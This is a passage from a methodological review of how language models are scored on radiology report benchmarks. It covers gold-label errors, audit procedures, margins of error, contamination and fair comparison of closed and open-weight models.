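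The team then let GPT-4 answer "uncertain", without giving it solved examples, and left the uncertain cases out of the score. Macro F1 rose from 91.5 to 97.4. (One of the paper's tables lists the starting figure as 93.0, but the macro and micro averages are swapped there; the scores for the four conditions average 91.5.) The largest gain was for pneumonia, where F1 rose from 75.7 to 92.3.

With the "uncertain" option, GPT-4 was more reliable on the cases it answered, but the scores with and without that option cover different items. Adding the option cut the number of scored reports that the gold labels marked as positive for pneumonia from 111 to 16. Across the four conditions, the number of scored positive cases fell from 538 to 290. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 was right to call the others uncertain, because the gold labels have no such category. A test that gives credit for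 "uncertain" needs people to mark which items are uncertain before any model is tested.

According to Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026), in *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, physicians with 2 to 10 years' experience made the Chest ImaGenome gold labels. Two of them labelled the critical steps and settled their differences, but only one labelled the simpler steps. Liu and colleagues add that the physicians were checking labels that a rule-based program had already proposed. People tend to accept a proposed label unless it is plainly wrong. The program's labels scored a macro F1 of 98.9 against the gold labels, higher than GPT-4's, but part of that score may reflect how rarely the physicians changed them.

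### What a review of the errors misses

Liu and colleagues reviewed the 45 RadNLI items on which GPT-4 and the gold label disagreed, but not the other 435. If GPT-4 and the annotators made the same mistake on one of those 435, the item counts as a correct answer and nobody has a reason to check it.

Reviewing only the items where a model disagrees with the gold label can raise its measured accuracy but not lower it. Correcting the 18 wrong labels among GPT-4's 45 disagreements would raise its accuracy from 90.6% to 94.4%. Finding items among the other 435 where GPT-4 and the label gave the same wrong answer would lower it.

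The bias makes comparisons between two models unfair. Suppose one model answers entailment for RadNLI's pneumothorax pair, matching the doubtful gold label, and a stricter model answers neutral. If researchers review only the first model's errors, they will never see this pair, and the stricter model will still lose a point for a defensible answer.

The number of bad labels that a review finds also depends on which model's errors the reviewers read. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, GPT-4o got 77.5% of the RadNLI test items right with a plain prompt. A review of its errors would have covered 108 items instead of 45 and might have found bad labels that the review of GPT-4's errors missed.

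Image datasets show the problem more clearly. *Self-Supervised Radiograph Anatomical Region Classification* (2024) tested a model that names the body part in an X-ray, using labels from a hospital's image archive. A radiologist reviewed the 328 test images on which the model and the archive disagreed, and found that the archive's label was wrong for 116 of them. The model was right on 98 of those 116, and counting these as correct helped raise its accuracy to 98.0%. The radiologist did not check the images on which the model and the archive agreed.

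Gitau, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling*, trained a model to identify types of white blood cell in microscope images. Expert haematologists reviewed all 1,789 images on which the model and the label disagreed. The label was wrong in 54.5% of them, the model was wrong in 34.9%, and 10.6% were ambiguous. The experts also reviewed 1,954 training images on which the model and the label agreed. Of these, 8.0% had the wrong label and 6.4% were ambiguous.

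Wrong labels are much rarer among the images where the model agreed with the label, but there are far more of these images. In the training set, the model agreed with about 31,500 labels and disagreed with about 1,460. The experts found 803 wrong labels among the disputed images, and the agreed images would contain about as many if only 2.5% of them were mislabelled. Their true error rate is uncertain because the sample of agreed images was balanced across cell types, which overrepresented the rare, harder ones. The model had also trained on these labels, so it may have learned some of their errors. Tests on radiology reports may have fewer errors among the agreed items, but only a review of those items can show that.

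### Relabelling chest CT reports

Yamagishi and colleagues used a language model to look for label errors in CT-RATE, a large public set of chest CT scans with their reports and labels for 18 abnormalities. Researchers use the labels to train and test models that read scans. The labels come from the reports, so the team could check them against the text.

GPT-5.4 read the findings and impression of 24,434 reports and marked each of 18 abnormalities as present or absent. It was told to count possible findings as present and unmentioned findings as absent. Its labels agreed with the existing ones for 96.4% of the 439,812 pairs of report and abnormality, with an overall kappa of 0.884. Kappa was above 0.80 for 17 of the 18 abnormalities.

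The exception was lymphadenopathy (abnormally enlarged lymph nodes), which had a kappa of 0.309 and accounted for nearly a third of all the disagreements. Some reports with a positive existing label seemed to mention only lymph nodes a few millimetres across, which are not necessarily abnormal. Others used abbreviations, denials or measurements that need interpretation. A rule about which nodes count as enlarged would probably have prevented many of these disagreements.

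Radiologists then judged 200 disputed labels against the reports. On the 100 lymphadenopathy labels, they sided with GPT-5.4 on 91 and with the existing label on 8, and accepted both on 1. On the 100 labels for the other 17 abnormalities, they sided with GPT-5.4 on 72 and with the existing label on 25, and accepted both on 3. Yamagishi and colleagues do not say whether the radiologists knew which labels came from GPT-5.4, so some of the support for GPT-5.4 could reflect trust in the newer labels.

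The team also had radiologists label 100 randomly chosen reports for all 18 abnormalities. On these reports, the gap between GPT-5.4's labels and the existing ones was much smaller than the verdicts might suggest. The existing labels had a macro F1 of 93.8, GPT-5.4's had 95.1, and a majority vote among GPT-5.4, its smaller version GPT-5.4 mini and the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 had 96.0. With only 100 reports, the margins of error overlap widely (89.8 to 97.8 for the existing labels and 93.6 to 98.4 for the vote), so the ranking is uncertain.

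Checking disputed items is an efficient way to find errors to correct, but these items are by design the worst part of the dataset. Only the random sample can be used to estimate how good the labels are overall, as Yamagishi and colleagues themselves point out.

Majority voting can also fail because two of the three voters, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, belong to the same family and will outvote DeepSeek if they share a mistake. GPT models will probably also have a small advantage in any test that uses the corrected labels as gold labels, because the labels will reflect the GPT voters' tendencies. Using voters from three different families would reduce both problems, but clinicians should still check a sample of the results.

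### A clinical comparison from outside radiology

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, a test whose labels had more serious problems. Each of its 1,047 test items asks a model to calculate a medical score from a patient's notes, such as one that estimates the risk of returning to hospital. Its makers had used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from each note and programs to calculate the score from them.

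The audit had three phases:

1. A model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reviewed each gold label together with the facts and formula behind it. The team ran it five times on each item and flagged a label if at least four runs found a clinically significant error. It flagged 279 labels, or 26.6%. A physician checked seven of these and agreed with all seven.
2. Gemini calculated each score again from the notes and the question alone, without seeing the gold label. It could look up formulas, run code and answer "unknown". The team accepted a new label if at least four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and another was very close. This gave 887 labels, of which 286 conflicted with the originals, including 66 for which Gemini concluded that the notes did not allow an answer. These 286 are 27.3% of the test set.
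3. Three physicians recalculated 50 of the most disputed items, one physician to each item, mostly without seeing either label. The new label matched the physician's answer on 37 items (74%) and the original label on 10 (20%).

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test labels are probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Both estimates of about 27% came from Gemini, which may make the same mistake in both phases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The physicians' results suggest that the original labels were correct for 20% of the 50 flagged items sampled. If the same were true of all the flagged items, the share of wrong labels found would be about 22%. The true share could be higher, though, because the 160 items on which Gemini's runs did not agree are probably the hardest and may contain many more errors. Even at 22%, the labels would be too inaccurate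 for precise comparisons between models.

The team then scored four leading models from early 2026 on the 887 relabelled items. The models got between 62.5% and 69.4% right against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points more against the revised ones. Most of the revised labels came from Gemini, so a model that reasons like Gemini may gain more than it should, but the physicians' sample makes it likely that most of the increase is real. Wrong labels also harm training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on the same items, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching Gemini's. On the physicians' 50 items, the copy trained on Gemini's labels scored 51.9% and the other scored 38.4%.

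Some of the disputes had no single right answer. One calculation converts methadone doses into equivalent doses of morphine, and official guidelines give different factors for it. Many notes describe an illness over several weeks, and the question did not specify the date for the score. A question about a radiology report that compares three scans has the same fault if it asks about "the effusion" without specifying which scan.

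MedCalc-Bench was not built from radiology reports, so its share of wrong labels can't be applied to RadQA or RadNLI. But an older model produced its labels by reading the text, and many new report benchmarks get their labels the same way, so they could well contain similar kinds of error.

### An audit procedure for a report benchmark

1. Write the labelling rules for hedged findings, unmentioned findings and references to earlier scans before anyone looks at the items. If a disputed label depends on a missing rule, add the rule and apply it to every similar item, including those that nobody has disputed.
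2. Draw a random sample from the whole test and, separately, collect the disputed items. Several models from different families should supply the disputes, so that no single model decides which labels come under review. If clinicians find 10 wrong labels in a random sample of 200, the error rate for the whole test is probably between 3% and 9%. A small test may not need sampling. At one minute per item, two clinicians could each relabel all 480 RadNLI test items in eight hours.
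3. Have two clinicians label each selected item independently. They should see the report and the question but not the existing gold label, any model's answer or each other's answers. Mix the random and disputed items so that they don't know which is which. Calculate their agreement from these first answers, before they discuss anything, and publish it. Hedged findings deserve extra attention. Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026), in *RadAnnotate*, found that uncertain observations were the hardest kind for a program to learn to label.
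4. Have a third clinician settle the differences and compare the result with the existing gold label. This clinician should mark each gold label as right, wrong or ambiguous. A wrong label has one correct replacement. An ambiguous item has at least two defensible answers, and replacing one with another would only change which models lose the point.
5. Repair ambiguous items where possible, by rewriting the question or accepting every defensible answer. Score the rest separately. If the report does not contain the answer, change the label to "unanswerable" and keep the item, as Ye and colleagues recommend.
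6. Score every model again on the corrected labels, including the models whose errors nobody reviewed, and publish the scores on the old labels beside the new ones. A reader can then see how much of a change came from the labels.
7. Release the corrected test under a new version number, with a list of every changed item, its old and new labels and the reason for the change. Keep the old version available, and state the version with every score.

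Ye and colleagues report that MedCalc-Bench's makers began posting revised versions in November 2025, with only brief notes on what had changed. When Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the scores Anthropic published in January 2026, they came much closer with the original version than with a later one. Someone comparing Anthropic's scores with another company's results on the revised test could mistake a change of labels for a difference between models.

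## How label errors and small test sets distort a score

An audit can estimate how many of a test's gold labels are wrong, but their effect on a model's score also depends on which items the model gets wrong. If its mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, the wrong labels usually lower its score. If it repeats the labeller's mistakes, they can raise its score, sometimes by enough to put a worse model ahead of a better one. Small test sets also add a margin of error.

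### Mistakes unrelated to the labeller's

Suppose a test has two possible answers, such as "entailed" and "not entailed". Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of gold labels that are wrong, and assume that the model is as accurate on the mislabelled items as on the others. The model scores a point when its answer and the label are both correct, which happens on a share *a*(1 − *e*) of the items. It also scores a point when both are wrong, because with only two possible answers the two must match. This happens on a share (1 − *a*)*e*.

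observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 5% of the labels in a yes/no test set are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that is truly right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, if its errors are independent of the label errors.

| True accuracy | 2% of labels wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
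| 95% | 93.2% | 90.5% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| 90% | 88.4% | 86.0% | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 80% | 78.8% | 77.0% | 74.0% | 68.0% |

Stronger models lose more points to label errors, so the gaps between models shrink. Rearranging the formula gives *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*), so every gap is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. A true gap of 5 points becomes 4.5 points when 5% of labels are wrong, and 3 points when 20% are.

With more than two possible answers, a wrong answer doesn't always match a wrong label, but this barely changes the score. On a three-label test with 5% of labels wrong, a model that is actually right 95% of the time would score 90.4% if its wrong answers were split evenly between the two incorrect options.

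Wrong labels also limit how high a good model can score. Liu and colleagues found 18 wrong labels in RadNLI, so a model that read every pair correctly would score at most 96.3% against the published labels.

Researchers who recheck their labels often conclude that their scores are slightly too low. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* tested models on Japanese case reports and found at least one gold label that needed correcting in 8 of 200 sampled test cases (4%). Most of the errors were missing expressions or misplaced span boundaries. The paper suggests that true performance may be slightly higher than measured, which is reasonable if the models did not make the same mistakes as the labellers.

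### Mistakes shared with the labeller

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 two-answer items have wrong labels. Model A truly answers 940 items correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's. Model B truly answers 920 correctly, but 40 of its 80 mistakes are the same as the labeller's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct answers | 940 | 920 |
| Points on the 950 correctly labelled items | 893 | 910 |
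| Points on the 50 mislabelled items | 3 | 40 |
| Score | 89.6% | 95.0% |

Model A answers 47 of the 50 mislabelled items correctly and is marked wrong on each. Model B answers only 10 of them correctly. Although A is 2 points better, it appears 5.4 points worse.

A short formula gives the same totals:

points = truly correct answers − mislabelled items + 2 × mistakes shared with the labeller

For A this is 940 − 50 + 6 = 896, and for B it is 920 − 50 + 80 = 950. Each extra shared mistake adds two points, so B needs only 10 more than A to make up its 20-item deficit. B would tie A with 13 shared mistakes and lead with 14.

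Model B's score equals that of a perfect model on this test. A score clearly above 1 − *e* is a warning sign, because a model whose mistakes are unrelated to the label errors could reach it only by luck. But a model can gain from sharing the labels' mistakes without scoring that high. If B shared 20 mistakes with the labels instead of 40, it would score 91.0%, which would look unremarkable and would still beat A.

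Models can learn a labeller's mistakes by training on labels from the same source. *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* simulated this kind of fault in dental X-rays by making all the boxes drawn around calculus (hardened plaque) too small or too large by a fixed factor. A model trained on oversized boxes can learn to draw oversized boxes, and it will then do well on a test set with the same fault. The researchers warn that noisy test data can hide the effects of noisy training data.

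Shared mistakes can also come from clinical practice. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, points out that a model may look accurate because it reproduces historical bias in the diagnoses used as labels. Using a labelling model from a different company does not rule out shared mistakes, since Farajiamiri, Sopa and Arasteh (2026) note that different language models may make correlated errors.

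The direct remedy is to audit the labels blind and then rescore the models. *TRIAGE* also recommends testing how results change under different labelling assumptions. For report questions, a tester could count "may represent pneumonia" as positive in one scoring and negative in another. If two models swap places, their ranking depends on that labelling choice.

### Rare findings

A small overall label error rate can cause a large error in the score for a rare finding. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to label 1,000 reports for a condition, then uses the labels to test a program that looks for the condition in the scans. The model correctly labels all 100 reports that affirm the condition, but its specificity is 95%, so it also marks 45 of the 900 negative reports as positive. A perfect program would find the 100 true cases and appear to miss the other 45, giving it an observed sensitivity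 of 100/145, or 69%. If the model's specificity were 90%, there would be 90 false positives and the observed sensitivity would fall to 100/190, or 53%.

A perfect program's observed sensitivity equals the labeller's positive predictive value, so it falls quickly as the condition becomes rarer. The table assumes that the labeller catches every true case.

| Prevalence | Labeller's specificity 99% | 95% | 90% |
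|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 5% | 84% | 51% | 34% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |

In the bottom left cell, 99% of the labels are correct, yet a perfect program still appears to miss half the cases. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* found that GPT-4o labelled reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb with 98.1% to 99.0% accuracy. Label errors at that rate would have little effect on scores for a common finding but could badly distort scores for a rare one.

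In a simulation of 10,000 synthetic cases, researchers varied the sensitivity and specificity of both the labelling model and the diagnostic model between 90% and 100%, running 5,000 random trials for each condition. When the disease was rare, a small drop in the labeller's specificity made the diagnostic model's sensitivity look much worse than it was. When the disease was common, the labeller's missed cases lowered the diagnostic model's observed specificity. At 90% prevalence, for example, a labeller that misses 5% of true cases makes a perfect model's specificity look like 69%.

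The abstract of the simulation's preprint gives a perfect model's observed sensitivity as about 53% at 10% prevalence when the labeller's specificity is 95%. By the arithmetic above, 53% corresponds to a specificity of 90%. At 95% specificity, the observed sensitivity would be 67% even if the labeller also missed 10% of the true cases. The general pattern holds, but the 53% figure should be quoted with a specificity of 90%.

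In the simulation, observed performance was mostly lower than true performance, partly because the researchers assumed that the labelling model and the diagnostic model made mistakes independently. A diagnostic model that shared the labeller's mistakes could look better than it was.

Real errors in hospital records have the same effect. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning* compared recorded diagnoses of gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy, with a validated set. Of 37,651 records, 771 wrongly listed the condition and 564 wrongly omitted it, so 3.5% were wrong. But only 3,388 of the 4,159 recorded cases were real, so a perfect model tested against the records would appear to have a sensitivity of 81%.

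The researchers also trained a model to predict the condition. Correcting its training labels made almost no difference to its performance, but correcting the test labels raised its average precision, which measures how well it ranked true cases above the rest. If the same holds for radiology reports, clinicians with limited time should correct the test set first.

Macro F1 is especially sensitive to errors in a rare label. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports affirm a pneumothorax and the gold labels wrongly mark 10 of the others as positive. A perfect model then has an accuracy of 99%, but its F1 for "yes" is 100/110, or 0.91, and its macro F1 is 0.95.

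### The margin of error on 480 items

Even with perfect labels, a score on a few hundred items is only an estimate of how the model would do on all items of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval shows how imprecise the estimate is. If many testers each drew their own sample of items and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* unrelated items, the interval is approximately:

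*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

GPT-4 answered 435 of RadNLI's 480 test items correctly, or 90.6%. The 95% margin of error is 2.6 points, which gives an interval from about 88% to 93%. For scores close to 100%, the Wilson interval works better than this simple formula, which gives a perfect score a margin of zero. By Wilson's formula, a model that gets 100 out of 100 items right could still have a true accuracy as low as 96%.

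Halving a score's margin of error takes four times as many test items. For a model that scores 90%, the 95% margin of error is 5.9 percentage points on 100 items, 2.7 on 480 and 1.3 on 2,000.

RadNLI's items are also not all independent, because Miura and colleagues labelled each pair in both directions. If a model always got both directions right or both wrong, the test would have only 240 independent items, and GPT-4's interval would widen to between 87% and 94%. The real interval lies between this one and the one that treats every item as independent.

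Adding test items doesn't reduce the effect of label errors. On a million two-answer items with 5% of the labels wrong, a perfect model scores 95.0%, which is 5 points too low, even though the margin of error is less than a tenth of a point.

### Ten patients

The 614 questions in RadQA's test set come from only about ten patients, or about 61 per patient. If a patient's reports use unusual wording or describe a complicated history, a model may fail many of that patient's questions for the same reason.

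Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if questions about the same patient are no more alike than questions about different patients, and 1 if the model gets all of a patient's questions right or all of them wrong. With *m* questions per patient, the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative is:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

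If ρ is 0.05, RadQA's 614 questions are equivalent to about 153 independent questions, and the margin of error on a score of 75 grows from 3.4 points to 6.9. If ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 87, and the margin is 9.1 points. These values of ρ are only illustrations, and the margins are upper limits, because token F1 gives partial credit and so varies less than right-or-wrong marking. But patients also contribute unequally. Patients in the whole dataset have an average of 10.1 reports, with a standard deviation of 8.2, so one or two patients could dominate a test set of ten and reduce the effective number of questions further.

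Writing more questions about the same patients would make the score very little more precise. If the correlation between results on questions about the same patient (ρ) is 0.05, a test covering ten patients can never give a more precise score than 200 unrelated questions would, however many questions it contains.

Soni and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of patients affects the score. Each of the eight models they fine-tuned on RadQA had a token F1 2.0 to 6.4 points higher on the development set than on the test set. Some of that gap comes from using the development set to choose settings. But the two physicians, who had no settings to choose, also did better on the development set, averaging 86.7 compared with 84.5 on the test set.

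The usual way to calculate an honest margin is to resample by patient, a form of the method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw as many patients as the test contains, at random and with replacement. With ten patients, some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the questions about the drawn patients, counting a patient's questions twice if that patient came up twice, and calculate the model's score.
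3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the scores.
4. Drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

Suppose ten patients have 60 questions each, and a model's average token F1 scores for the ten patients are 90, 88, 85, 82, 80, 75, 70, 65, 60 and 55. The overall score is 75. Treating the 600 questions as unrelated gives a margin of at most 3.5 points, or 71.5 to 78.5. Resampling by patient gives roughly 68 to 82. That range is still too narrow, because ten patients are too few to estimate well how much patients vary. The *t*-interval, a standard formula that allows for the small number of patients, gives about 66 to 84.

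### Testing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, the tester should compare them item by item. McNemar's test uses only the items on which exactly one model is right, because the others provide no evidence about which model is better. If the models were equally good, each would be right on about half of the items used.

Suppose one model gets 435 RadNLI items right and another gets 425. The total scores are the same in both rows below.

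| Items only the first model got right | Items only the second got right | Probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |

In the first row the models rarely disagree, and the first model is right nearly every time they do, so the difference is probably real. In the second row the same 10-item lead could easily be due to chance. The models' separate confidence intervals, about 88% to 93% and 86% to 91%, overlap in both rows, so overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good. To run the test, a reader needs each model's answer to every item, which is a good reason for researchers to publish them.

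McNemar's test also assumes unrelated items. For RadQA, a tester can resample patients, score both models on each sample, and record the difference. If the middle 95% of the differences includes zero, the data don't show which model is better. Counting wins by patient is a cruder check. With ten patients, a split of eight to two is weak evidence that one model is better, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. They would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to one only 2% of the time.

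Testing many models makes lucky results more likely. Sinha and McDonald's 13 models form 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally good, testing every pair with a 5% false-alarm rate would still produce about four "significant" differences on average.

None of these tests can detect a labeller's influence. In the 1,000-item example, Model B leads Model A by 54 points despite being the worse model. Even if the models never lost a point on the same item, this lead would be highly significant under McNemar's test, with a chance below 1 in 10,000 of arising between equal models.

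### When a gap is too small to interpret

Two models should count as tied unless the gap between them passes both of these checks.

1. **Chance.** The 95% interval for the difference, resampled by patient, excludes zero. A reader who has only the published scores can use a rougher threshold of 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the average of the two scores. If the items come from only about ten patients, it is sensible to double it.
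2. **Labels.** The gap is more than twice the label error rate, or it remains after both models have been scored again on corrected labels. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which one model repeats all of the labeller's mistakes and the other repeats none. A gap smaller than this may still be real, but the scores alone can't establish it.

The gap should also be larger than the difference between repeated runs of either model.

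On RadNLI, GPT-4's macro F1 was 9.5 points above that of the best earlier radiology model. If macro F1 is treated as accuracy, the chance threshold is about 4.5 points, or 6.5 if the test has only 240 independent pairs. The 18 known label errors are 3.75% of the items, so the label threshold is twice that, or 7.5 points. The gap exceeds both thresholds, but five more wrong labels would raise the label threshold above 9.5 points, and the gap would then fail that check until someone rescored both models.

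Most gaps between leading models on RadQA are too small to interpret. At scores near 72 with 614 questions, gaps under about 5 points could be due to chance, and doubling that threshold to account for the ten patients gives 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick were 0.7 points apart, and Gemini 3 Flash was 2.7 points behind the best fine-tuned model. The 16-point gap between the best and worst of Sinha and McDonald's 13 models exceeds the threshold, but it cannot be checked against label errors without an estimate of RadQA's error rate.

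A one-point lead can reverse when models are tested on different patients. Soni and colleagues fine-tuned one model on Wikipedia questions and then RadQA, and another on Wikipedia questions, emrQA and then RadQA. The second model's exact-match score was 1.0 point higher on the development patients, but the first model's was 1.1 points higher on the test patients.

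## Comparing closed and open-weight models fairly

A hospital that wants a language model to read its reports can pay for a closed model or run an open-weight one on its own machines. Test scores can help it choose only if both models had the same chance to do well.

The fair way to compare models depends on the question. A researcher who asks which model reads reports better should give both models the same reports, instructions and solved examples. A hospital choosing which system to install should let each option use its strengths, for instance by fine-tuning an open-weight model on the hospital's reports. Comparing that model with a closed model that has only a prompt makes sense for the hospital, but it doesn't show which model was better before fine-tuning.

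For either purpose, a tester can use the same items, gold labels and scoring program for every model and put equal effort into each model's prompt. Nobody outside the companies can equalise what the models saw in training, or remove the filters and software between a user and a closed model, so the tester has to report these differences for the comparison to be fair.

### Where the reports may go

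The rules on patient data determine which models a researcher can test. In PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0*, users of RadQA and RadNLI promise not to share their access, but the agreement does not mention language models. In April 2023, PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* explained that sending records through OpenAI's API or using them in ChatGPT would break that promise. It suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service instead, if researchers opted out of human review, in which company staff may read what users submit.

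The current rule, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), does not endorse any service. It requires zero data retention, meaning that an outside company must not store the records, and the researcher must ensure this. PhysioNet also advises researchers to check that the company will not train on the data or let staff read them, and to avoid any service whose practices they cannot verify. Even a service that promises zero retention may keep traces in logs or caches. PhysioNet strongly recommends running models locally.

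A researcher with suitable hardware can therefore test any open-weight model on MIMIC reports, but can test a closed model only if its maker or a cloud company offers it on these terms. Sinha and McDonald ran all 13 of their models, including the seven open-weight ones, through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI after confirming zero data retention on both. They tested two of OpenAI's open-weight models but none of its closed ones, so their results don't show how OpenAI's best models do on RadQA.

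The rules also limit how researchers can share models. Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), any model derived from MIMIC counts as sensitive, and anyone sharing one should do so on PhysioNet under the same agreement. A team that fine-tunes an open-weight model on RadQA should not post the weights on a public site for others to test.

Other reports come with different terms. CT-RATE's licence allows non-commercial use, and Yamagishi and colleagues chose Microsoft's cloud to send its reports to GPT-5.4 because Microsoft states that it does not train on customers' prompts. Hospital policy and the law govern the use of a hospital's own reports, and often prohibit sending them outside the hospital.

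### Items that a model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test items, or the text they come from, in a model's training data. Suppose two models would each answer 80% of new questions correctly, but one has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test. That model will score 82%. If it has memorised half, it will score 90%, and its 10-point lead will look like a difference in ability.

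Training on a question and its gold label gives a model a larger advantage than training on the report alone. The prompt already contains the report, so having trained on its text helps little, but a model that has trained on the gold label can answer correctly without using the report.

Contamination is hard to rule out for either kind of model. Makers of open-weight models publish the weights but usually not the training data, and nobody can recover a list of training texts from the weights. Sinha and McDonald did not test for contamination, and they point out that the makers of most of the 13 models they evaluated have not disclosed the training data.

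PhysioNet's licence forbids redistribution, which makes it less likely that RadQA or RadNLI ended up in a training set but doesn't rule it out. Miura and colleagues' public download page for RadNLI includes several sentence pairs with their gold labels, and research papers print others. Many online services also keep what users submit by default, so one careless researcher could put a whole test set into a company's records. The zero-retention rule therefore protects the benchmark as well as the patients.

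Researchers can send a public dataset to any closed model, but any company could have trained on it. A hospital's private reports are the least likely to be in a model's training data, but researchers are also the least free to send them to a closed model.

A tester can check for contamination by giving a model the first half of a test item and asking for the rest. A word-for-word continuation is strong evidence that the model has memorised the item, but a failure to continue proves little. With an open-weight model, the tester can also see the probability the model assigns to each word of the test text, and suspiciously high probabilities suggest that the text was in its training data. Closed services may hide these probabilities, as Liu and colleagues found with GPT-4 in 2023.

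A better remedy is to write new questions about reports that radiologists dictated after all the tested models were released. If that is impossible, comparing two prompts for the same model is still fairly safe, because any contamination affects both scores.

### How much the prompt matters

Liu and colleagues tested how well three OpenAI models extracted findings and body parts from MIMIC reports. The models had to mark each term and label it present, absent or uncertain, and an answer counted only if its wording and label both matched the gold answer. The table gives their F1 scores, computed over all terms together. The models are long outdated, but the pattern is still instructive.

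| Solved examples in the prompt | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.2 | 47.1 | 36.6 |
| 10, chosen at random | 83.2 | 70.6 | 88.3 |
| 200, chosen at random | not tested | not tested | 91.5 |
| 200, chosen for similarity to the test sentence | not tested | not tested | 92.8 |

GPT-4 was the worst of the three models with one example and the best with ten. The task has its own conventions about which words belong to a term, and GPT-4 could learn them only from examples. Its initial ranking was probably not due to weaker radiology knowledge than the older models had. A researcher who tested with only one example would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

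A similar reversal occurred on RadNLI, where the prompt contained no examples. Without chain-of-thought prompting, ChatGPT had a macro F1 of 45.4 and text-davinci-003 had 55.9. When Liu and colleagues prompted the models to reason first, ChatGPT's score rose to 70.5 and text-davinci-003's to 64.9.

The prompt can also favour either closed or open-weight models. In Jiang and colleagues' study, including five examples in the prompt helped Llama 3.1 much more than GPT-4o.

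The same prompt does not always work for every model. Wang and colleagues used one prompt for five models but had to add a line for MedGemma to make it reply with only a 0 or a 1. Sinha and McDonald wrote a separate system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the question) for each family of models, with a shared description of the task. This approach seems right. Each model should get the same information about the task, but the tester can adapt the formatting to the model. To keep the effort equal, the tester can decide in advance to try the same number of prompts for each model, say five, on the development patients.

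### A ten-point gap on RadNLI

Liu and colleagues reported a macro F1 of 87.8 on RadNLI for GPT-4 without chain-of-thought prompting. In *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a year after GPT-4, answered only 77.5% of the same 480 test items correctly. The gap could have several causes.

- **The measure.** One figure is a macro F1 and the other an accuracy. This explains almost nothing, because GPT-4's accuracy and macro F1 on RadNLI were only about a point apart.
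- **The model.** Liu and colleagues used a version called gpt-4-32k. GPT-4o is a different model, and a newer model can be worse at a particular task.
- **The instructions.** Liu and colleagues defined the three labels in their prompt. The prompt for GPT-4o only listed them, so it had to decide for itself where "entailment" ends and "neutral" begins, which is also where RadNLI's gold labels are most open to dispute.
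- **The handling of replies.** A reply such as "neutral, leaning towards entailment" is right, wrong or unusable, depending on the scoring program.
- **Chance.** On RadNLI, chance rarely puts equally good models more than 5 to 7 points apart, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 10.

The difference in prompts is the most likely cause of the gap, since changing the prompt moved ChatGPT's score by 25 points, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. A researcher would have to run both models with both prompts, but OpenAI has since retired gpt-4-32k. Until someone tests GPT-4o with the other prompt, neither figure should serve as "the score of GPT-4-class models on RadNLI".

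### Versions and settings

A model's everyday name may cover several versions, so Sinha and McDonald list the exact identifier of each model. The identifier for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains a date, 20250929, which fixes the version. Those for their two Gemini models end in "preview" and have no date, so a later researcher cannot be sure of getting the same model.

Researchers disagree about whether closed or open-weight models are easier to keep constant. *Implementation of a Locally Deployed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct Pipeline for Structured Classification* points out that cloud services generally keep the version and default settings fixed throughout a study, whereas a local model adds variables such as the version of the software that runs it. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) counts stability as an advantage of local models, because a hospital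 can freeze one and record every change. The two views concern different periods. A closed model will probably stay the same for the weeks a study takes, but its maker decides when to withdraw it. A hospital can keep a local model for as long as it likes, though another team would also need to copy the software and settings to reproduce its answers.

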